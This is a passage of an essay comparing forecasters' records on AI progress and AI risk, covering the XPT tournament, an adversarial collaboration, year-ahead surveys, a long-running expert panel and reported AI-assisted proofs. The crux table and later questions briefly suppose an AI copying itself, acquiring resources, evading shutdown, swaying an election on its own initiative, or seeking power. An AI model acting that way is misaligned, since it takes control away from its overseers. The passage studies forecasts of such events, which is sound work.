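Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for 2023. The MATH result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. He judges the Metaculus community about as accurate as himself, or slightly better (*AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt, 2023). Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again put MMLU far too low, so experience of one surprise evidently helped some people more than others. Steinhardt's success rests on only two questions, but he had also published his reasoning, and he correctly expected larger models to drive most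 of the MMLU improvement.

In these contests, the usual error changed from expecting progress too early to expecting it too late, at least for test scores. Simon, Minsky and Good had expected human-level machines decades too soon, while the forecasters of 2021 expected too little progress within a single year. Tetlock describes the opposite error in his interview, saying that people generally expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. But the two eras' forecasts concern different things, and someone can underestimate next year's mathematics scores and still expect human-level AI too soon.

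Steinhardt's results show that forecasters with strong general records still underestimated AI, even when they were paid for accuracy. He didn't ask them how they framed AI's impact, so the results can't show whether those who expected transformation did better.

AI systems have since overtaken these benchmarks. By 2025 forecasters were predicting scores on FrontierMath, a far harder set of problems, and Epoch AI found that their median prediction of 40% was almost exactly right. According to a May 2026 newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math* page, the classic reasoning benchmarks are dead, and designers of new tests should give up at least one familiar feature, such as short tasks, easy grading or the assumption that human experts will outperform AI.

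## Tournaments in which worried and sceptical forecasters answered the same questions

Unlike Steinhardt's contests, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) covered both near-term progress and long-run danger. Between June and October 2022, the same people forecast events that would resolve within a few years and gave probabilities for AI catastrophe and extinction by 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields related to existential risk, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. Participants forecast alone at first, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then in mixed teams. They could revise their forecasts after each round of discussion. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament and that it had 59 questions.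 The institute gives a total of 172, presumably because it counts each target date as a separate question.

The institute rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030 and used reciprocal scoring for later dates. It also gave prizes for good written explanations, which gave participants a reason to persuade each other. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for experts to bring knowledge, superforecasters to bring skill, and the two groups to converge on good estimates. After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much.

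### The gap on AI

The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as AI reducing the population below 5,000. The table gives each group's median.

| AI risk | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
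| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters'. The smallest numbers deserve less weight because changing the answer format moved the public's estimates by a much larger factor.

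Superforecasters also considered AI risk worth addressing. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Part of the gap may have little to do with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. It also said the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. But a commenter on the institute's announcement points out that nuclear experts put extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, while superforecasters put it at 0.074%. The experts' figure is 7.4 times higher, almost the same ratio as for AI. Experts may be more willing than superforecasters to give extinction a noticeable probability,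 whatever the cause.

The experts weren't a random sample of their fields either. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk, so their median is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed.

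### Who saw AI progress coming?

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
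| QuALITY score (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off every time. On the olympiad, the median superforecaster expected the first AI gold medal in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. It came in 2025, about three years after the tournament.

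The experts' log score was better by about 1.0 per question, which corresponds to giving the actual outcomes nearly three times as much probability. All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one observation than to four, and the lead is less impressive than it would be if they were independent.

Participants had some warning, because Google published Minerva's surprisingly high MATH score on 30 June 2022, during the tournament, and they could revise their forecasts until the end of October. The superforecasters' larger errors are also consistent with the record of Hypermind's forecasters in Steinhardt's contests, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews.

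Superforecasters made a similar error about the inputs to AI. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a model to estimate when companies will be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. In 2020, it gave a median date of 2050. With the XPT superforecasters' figures for hardware prices, spending and efficiency, the same model gives about 2090, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. By 2023, the price of computing was outside the superforecasters' 90% range, and Cotra's forecast was closer. A modest error about hardware prices over a few years can push a long-range forecast back by decades.

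### Too much faith in green technology

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology, so general caution does not explain well why they underestimated progress in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

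In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. Specialists may tend to expect fast change in their own field. If so, the AI experts did better partly because theirs was the field that sped up. But the AI and climate experts were mostly different people, so the figures can't show that any individual had this tendency.

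### Equal scores and a missing correlation

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Well-educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the questions separated informed forecasters from uninformed ones.

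The experts' lead on AI could disappear when all the questions are combined, because the four results above come from only about a tenth of them. The rest covered subjects such as bioweapons, nuclear weapons and carbon capture.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation. But on these questions, neither the median nor the superforecasters and experts measurably outperformed simple trend extrapolation.

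The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their beliefs about risk in 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones.

This is good evidence against a strong relationship. If all 169 people were included in the analysis, the margin of error on a correlation of zero would be about ±0.15, so a true correlation of 0.5 would almost certainly have shown up. A weak relationship could easily have been missed, because a score from 38 questions depends a lot on luck, which shrinks the measured correlation. If half the variation in scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14, inside the margin of error.

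We can also learn little about AI in particular from this result. The people who understood machine learning best might have done well on the AI questions and no better than average on hydrogen prices, and most of that difference would not show in an overall score.

The participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 short-run indicators, so their accuracy scores could not differ much. More questions of the same kind would do little to show which group was more accurate, because that requires questions on which the groups disagree.

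Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and that they overestimated how worried other people were. The researchers suggest this happened because participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when nobody would soon prove them wrong.

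That is plausible, but an accurate forecaster could produce the same pattern. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far exceeds human ability should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating other people's worry is better evidence of bias, because the researchers could check how worried those people were.

Some skilled forecasters are also much more worried than the XPT superforecasters. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, the group Steinhardt paid for a separate forecast, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. This isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe, because the events differ. But the Samotsvety estimate makes it hard to argue that forecasting skill leads people to low estimates.

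As discussed earlier, forecasters with better reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. The superforecasters' advantage may come from familiarity, since they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other.

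### Eight weeks of argument

Many readers of the XPT results suspected that the two sides had barely engaged. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants hadn't really encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions probably wasn't enough. Participants commenting on the announcement complained about slow replies, messy notes and mostly anonymous teammates.

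In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a follow-up designed to rule out that explanation. In April and May 2023, they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, came from the XPT, where each had put the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 below 1%. The eleven worried participants were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. They were recruited through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through a wider search.

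The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Pairs from opposite sides held video calls every two weeks and tried to summarise each other's views. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would.

| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Median before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median after | 0.12% | 20% |
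| Mean before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean after | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Highest and lowest after | 2% and 0.0001% | 55% and 2.4% |

At the end, the sceptics' highest estimate was still below the worried group's lowest. No one in the worried group raised their estimate. Six lowered theirs, but three of them did so because of the political response to GPT-4, so the arguments themselves had very little effect.

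An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Some of the gap could have come from sceptics who expected AI to kill billions of people but leave a few survivors. To check, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years. Under this milder definition, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the worried group's to 32%, which left a gap of 31 percentage points.

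The two sides also split the problem into steps in opposite ways. Sceptics argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard and that people would fight back. Worried participants argued that survival requires many things to go right. Multiplying the probabilities of many required steps tends to give a low number, so the sceptics' approach makes catastrophe look unlikely and the worried participants' approach makes it look likely. Each side could therefore reach its answer without misunderstanding the other.

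### What would change their minds

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, short-run questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-run risk. They forecast the most promising ones, usually spending about ten minutes on each. The table shows some events that would greatly change one side's estimate of the long-run risk. The median estimates started at about 0.1% for sceptics and 25% for the worried group. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.

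| Event by 2030 | Side | Chance that side gave it | Risk estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | Sceptics | 5% | 1% |
| An AI system sways a democratic election on its own initiative | Sceptics | 0.3% | 1% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Sceptics | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | Worried | 20% | 6% |
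| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | Worried | 11.5% | 40% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | Worried | 5% | 2% |

The most informative question for each side was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Sceptics would revise their estimates if superforecasters did, and worried participants would do so if alignment researchers did. The median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate if alignment researchers halved theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think people reasonably expect trusted peers to have learned something new, but forecasters who rely on such a question mostly leave someone else to judge the evidence.

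Sceptics otherwise wanted demonstrations and gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. They would raise their estimates tenfold if evaluators found the dangerous abilities in the third row. Whether evaluators would find them was also the best question for bringing the two sides together, mainly because worried participants would lower their estimates slightly if the evaluators found nothing. In one typical pair, finding the abilities would widen the gap from about 23 percentage points to 30, because the worried member would raise their estimate by much more than the sceptic would.

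The two sides' scores can also differ widely on a question that isn't relevant to danger. The worried group gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, and the sceptics gave 10%. The worried group will do better by 2.1 on the log score if this happens, and the sceptics will do better by 1.5 if it doesn't. Yet the median member of each side said the answer wouldn't change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

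### When the danger comes

The two sides disagreed much less about whether AI would become powerful this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%.

The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that would still need people, and some thought AI would also need strong physical abilities before it could do severe harm.

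The worried group gave a 40% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being. The sceptics gave 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute takes this as substantial evidence that much of the disagreement is about timing. That is probably right, but the question added milder disasters as well as extending the period. A sceptic might expect widespread misery in 2700 and still think extinction very unlikely at any date.

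The forecasters' starting assumptions closely resembled the framings. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, as people who hold the gradual framing do. The worried group started from the arrival of humans, which often led to the extinction of less intelligent species such as large mammals. Each side had chosen its reference class before looking at any particular AI system, and neither gave it up after eight weeks of discussion.

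### Speed and danger

The AI experts were more worried than the superforecasters and less wrong about AI progress. Faster progress makes several routes to catastrophe more plausible because it leaves less time for safety research and regulation, so someone whose low estimate of extinction risk depended on AI arriving late should raise it. But the experts' smaller errors about progress don't by themselves show that they are more likely to be right about extinction.

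In a follow-up survey to the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts who answered raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before they agreed on the speed of progress and six times afterwards. When the survey instead specified a year of 15% economic growth by 2070, it was three times as high. On a logarithmic scale, differences over timing account for between a fifth and half of the gap.

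Superforecasters had given a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070. Their answers imply a risk of about 0.11% if it doesn't arrive by then. If the surprises since 2022 led them to raise the 13% to 50%, their estimate of extinction would become

$$0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 0.11\% \approx 0.55\%$$

That is more than double their original estimate, but well below the experts' 2%. Even if they were certain that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, their estimate would rise only to 1%. The calculation is rough, because medians from different questions don't combine exactly and the follow-up didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction. But it shows that superforecasters could admit a large error about how fast AI would progress and still reject the experts' view of the danger without contradicting themselves.

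A more serious objection is that if superforecasters underestimated AI because they assume the world changes slowly, they may have underestimated its dangers for the same reason, including the dangers they would expect once powerful AI exists. On the climate questions, superforecasters expected more change than occurred. This is evidence against a general tendency to assume slow change, but it doesn't rule out one specific to AI.

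The experts' advantage also has a simpler explanation, which is that AI specialists read the research, and knowing about new training methods helps them predict test scores whether or not they fear extinction. Comparing worried and unworried AI experts on the same AI questions would separate the effect of worry from that of knowledge. But with only about 30 experts and one shared trend behind the results, only a very large difference would be convincing.

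The second reading therefore fits the evidence better. The worried group forecast the speed of AI progress more accurately, which justifies sceptics raising their estimates moderately. But the resolved questions provide little evidence on the main disputes about danger, which are whether AI systems will develop harmful goals, whether an advanced system could kill everyone, and how well governments and companies would respond.

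Some questions from the adversarial collaboration come closer. One is whether, by 2030, developers will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million because it sought power. The median worried participant gave this a 30% chance and the median sceptic 5%. The worried group will do better by 1.8 on the log score if it happens, but the sceptics will do better by only 0.3 if it doesn't, because the worried group also thought it would probably not happen.

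## Year-ahead surveys and repeated expert panels

Most of the XPT's questions still have no answer, and its participants last revised their forecasts in October 2022. Surveys about the end of the coming year let researchers score every forecast each January. Panels that question the same people for several years also show how forecasters change their minds in response to events.

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a year-ahead survey for 2025. The 421 respondents came mostly from its newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though four-fifths of that group had five years or less. Half of respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that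 these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

### Test scores

Five of the eleven questions asked for the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2025. The starting scores below include OpenAI's o3, which the company announced in December 2024, after some people had already answered. The last column is a pace ratio, here the actual gain divided by the median forecast gain.

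| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
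| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

The middle ratio is 1.1, so AI progressed on these tests about as fast as the typical respondent expected. Hypermind's forecasters had missed by a factor of 7.5 on MATH three years earlier.

Some of the precision is probably luck. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models available at the time might have scored higher. On FrontierMath, o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open, so the median of 40% combines answers from people who had seen that jump and people who hadn't.

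On Cybench, many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking competitions attracts scrutiny. Others called the test hard without extrapolating from its past scores. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected scores to keep climbing steeply until they neared a ceiling of about 90%, but scores stopped at 81%. Epoch AI found this slightly puzzling, since 87% of the problems could be solved by at least one of the models it had tested.

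### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

Four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels in its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for tracking dangerous abilities in its models. The last two questions were about money and public opinion.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risk rises to medium | Low | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises to high | Medium | 30% | Yes |
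| Model autonomy risk rises to medium | Low | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion risk rises to high | Medium | 40% | None (OpenAI dropped the category) |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

On the three risk questions that have resolved, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26 and an average log score of 0.72. Answering 50% each time would have scored slightly better, at 0.25 and 0.69. The median forecasts did worse because of one bad forecast, the 30% on weapons.

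Many respondents argued that a model was unlikely to help an expert develop a new kind of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But under OpenAI's definition, a model could also qualify as high risk by giving meaningful help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, and respondents underestimated that possibility. They were also forecasting a company's decision about its own products, which is only indirect evidence of how much the models would help someone make a weapon.

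The survey's outdated starting figure explains only part of the revenue error, because revenue grew about 4.8 times during the year. Some people may have forecast total revenue for 2025 instead of annualised revenue (December's revenue multiplied by twelve). But of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly meant the annualised figure and only two clearly meant the total.

The respondents who most overestimated public concern expected job losses and worries about safety to make it rise suddenly. The most worried participants in the XPT had also overestimated how worried other people were. People who think a great deal about AI danger may find it hard to imagine how little most voters think about it.

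Epoch AI suggests that respondents did better on benchmarks because they had more good data to extrapolate from. The question format also helped, because a percentage score can't go above 100, which limits how far a forecast can fall short. Revenue has no such limit. Test scores and revenue both rose quickly, but they measure different things, and how well revenue indicates adoption is a separate question.

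### Short timelines against long ones

Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. Those with shorter timelines forecast higher benchmark scores. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. The group with longer timelines was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The comparison is a weak test of the transformative framing against the gradual one because the sample contained few people who expected gradual change. If half of the 421 expected human-level machines by 2030 and 90% expected them by 2040, about 170 of the 210 or so people in the later group expected them in the 2030s, and only about 40 gave a date after 2040. The result mainly shows that people who expected a transformation in five years forecast 2025 about as well as people who expected one in ten or fifteen.

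The respondents had also chosen to answer, and many of them probably read the same newsletters and argued from the same graphs. People with shared sources tend to make the same mistakes. If nearly everyone predicts that revenue will triple, the survey can't show whether short or long timelines lead to better revenue forecasts.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued publicly that human-level AI is decades away. As Epoch AI explains, someone with such a long timeline can still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, because they doubt that benchmarks measure much of what real work requires. A fairer comparison would need more people like Erdil and more questions about useful work.

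### One forecaster's record

Ajeya Cotra, who built the 2020 model of when companies could afford to train transformative AI, came third in the survey. Grading her own forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she set nearly all the benchmark scores too high, except FrontierMath, which she had forecast about a week before o3's jump. Her forecast for annualised revenue was too low, at about $17 billion, a little over half the actual figure.

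Cotra points out that this reverses the conventional wisdom that people underestimate progress on tests and overestimate how useful AI will be. Her explanation of the revenue error changed as she wrote. She first thought she had misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025, which was very close to $17 billion. Then she concluded that she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure. Other forecasters' after-the-fact explanations deserve some caution too, since even a careful forecaster couldn't be sure a year later how she had reached a number.

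In January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the end of that year, which included five pairs of tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each pair and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. She checked all ten on 13 August (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

| Area | Easier task (80%) | By August | Harder task (20%) | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
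| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done, but possible by December |
| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel of low commercial quality | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one | Not done |
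| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal would publish | Done in spirit |

AI's progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, while its progress in logistics and video was roughly on schedule. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching the tasks 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. She had also forecast that by December AI would complete half of the software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By early March, that forecast already seemed too conservative to her.

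Her probabilities may still turn out well calibrated. She expected AI to manage four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones by the end of the year. The final tally could match that exactly if someone makes the four-minute video, nobody demonstrates the birthday party, and the mathematics paper counts.

Several of the verdicts depend on judgement. Cotra used two AI models, Fable and Sol, to help with the grading, and they gave different verdicts on the birthday party. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. A forecaster who tested AI on vaguer assignments might have found progress slower than predicted.

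Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control. She added that most likely "nothing too crazy" would happen that year. If 2026 ends without a loss of control, her 0.5% forecast will get a log score of 0.005, almost the same as the perfect score of 0 that a 0% forecast would get.

AI Digest has opened a 2026 edition of its survey, which nobody can fully score until the year is over.

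### A panel that keeps answering

The AI Digest survey took whoever volunteered, but the Forecasting Research Institute selected participants more carefully for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts made up of highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. The paper's co-authors include Tetlock and Narayanan, who is a leading defender of the gradual framing.

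Panellists receive a new set of questions each month. For many questions, they give a median forecast, a low figure that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. They can also explain their reasoning in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. According to a summary by the EA Forum Team, LEAP will continue through 2028, which should eventually give each regular panellist a long forecasting record.

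In the first three surveys, about half of the total variation in the forecasts came from each expert's stated uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists, so profession does not seem to explain why some experts expect faster change than others. Most of the experts' forecasts implied much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies were predicting.

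One repeated question comes close to measuring how panellists frame AI's impact. It uses Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panellists assign a probability to each level that AI might reach by 2040. The gradual camp's favourite comparison is electricity, so a panellist who puts most of her probability on level 8 agrees with that camp about the size of the change, although she may expect it sooner.

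LEAP asked this question in the summer of 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

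These are small changes for nine months of rapid progress. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% moved down by more than one level. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%, and the most common choice among superforecasters moved from level 7 to level 8. Many panellists had therefore moved towards comparing AI with electricity, and experts gave only a 35% chance to anything bigger.

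In the 2026 survey, LEAP also asked about artificial general intelligence. It defined this as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must do this for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and then gave the year they expected this to happen if it did.

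The median expert gave an 80% chance that it happens this century. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates would be later without that assumption. For experts, an 80% chance this century and a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it happens this century imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The median expert put 75% of the conditional probability before 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% in very roughly 2057.

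Half of the AI Digest respondents had expected a harder milestone, which seems to include physical work, by 2030. Groups of forecasters who follow AI closely can evidently predict dates that are two decades or more apart.

### Forecasts that events overtook

Some of LEAP's forecasts have already proved too low. In November and December 2025, it asked experts to forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median forecast was 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

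A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. Each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, so luck could easily move a score by ten points in either direction. The 2026 forecast would have been too low even if GPT-5.2 had solved only three. The 2030 forecast is less clearly wrong, since future sets of problems may be harder, but it would be surprising if the score took five years to rise from 33%.

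In the spring 2026 survey, panellists forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, as estimated by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The estimate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the figure had risen by more than four-fifths of the amount the median expert expected over about eight months.

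The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on this subject. They put even odds on eight-hour tasks by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. In the XPT, superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts on every resolved AI question. They may have learned from those errors, although the two projects didn't have exactly the same members.

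These early results exaggerate how often LEAP's forecasts are too low. If a panellist forecasts 33% by 2030, her forecast is shown to be too low as soon as a model passes 33%, which could happen within weeks, but it can't be shown to be too high until the end of 2030. The first long-range forecasts to fail will therefore nearly always be underestimates, even on a panel with no bias. Cotra's August check has the same problem, since AI can complete a task early but a miss can't be confirmed until the deadline. The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because all its questions closed on the same day, and some of its benchmark forecasts were too high while others were too low.

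Even so, progress that an unbiased panel expects to take five years should rarely happen within weeks. How quickly these forecasts failed is better evidence that LEAP's experts were too cautious about coding than how many failed.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the solution of each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040. The median expert gave 60%. A quarter gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

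Less than a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI posted *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which presents a proof by one of the company's internal systems that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem*, 10,000 AI agents were working on the problem together by the final stage, and they finished about 88 hours after the project began.

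On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

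LEAP's wording required only substantial help from AI, which settles most arguments over credit. Alpöge says that Claude supplied the crucial steps and "far outpaced me" near the end, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award him the prize, whose rules date from before AI, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Those rules also require a two-year wait after mathematicians accept a solution. Even if LEAP waited for the institute, the answer could come long before 2040.

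A 60% forecast for something that happened is reasonable, with a Brier score of 0.16 and a log score of 0.51. The experts were much less accurate about timing, though this is an inference because LEAP didn't ask them for a year. A 60% chance spread evenly over the 15 years to 2040 is only 4% a year, and anyone who expected AI to improve steadily would have put even less on the first year. Few of the experts can have expected two solutions by the end of 2026.

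Other informed people were surprised. Some forecasters had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproved until 2035. A month before Alpöge's announcement, the leading mathematician Terence Tao suggested that humans and AI might prove it by 2050, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Cotra had come closer in January with her 20% chance of a publishable mathematics paper. Her later worry that AI might prove theorems without being able to explain them also fits the Riemann proof, which Alpöge released as code without a version that people could read.

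People with different framings drew different lessons from the proof. Yudkowsky said people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the mathematical result that would be a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes him but also raises the possibility that such ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Cotra had found the same contrast in August. The gradual framing allows for brilliant results in a narrow field alongside slow change elsewhere, so the proof is stronger evidence against forecasts of slow progress in mathematics than against that framing.

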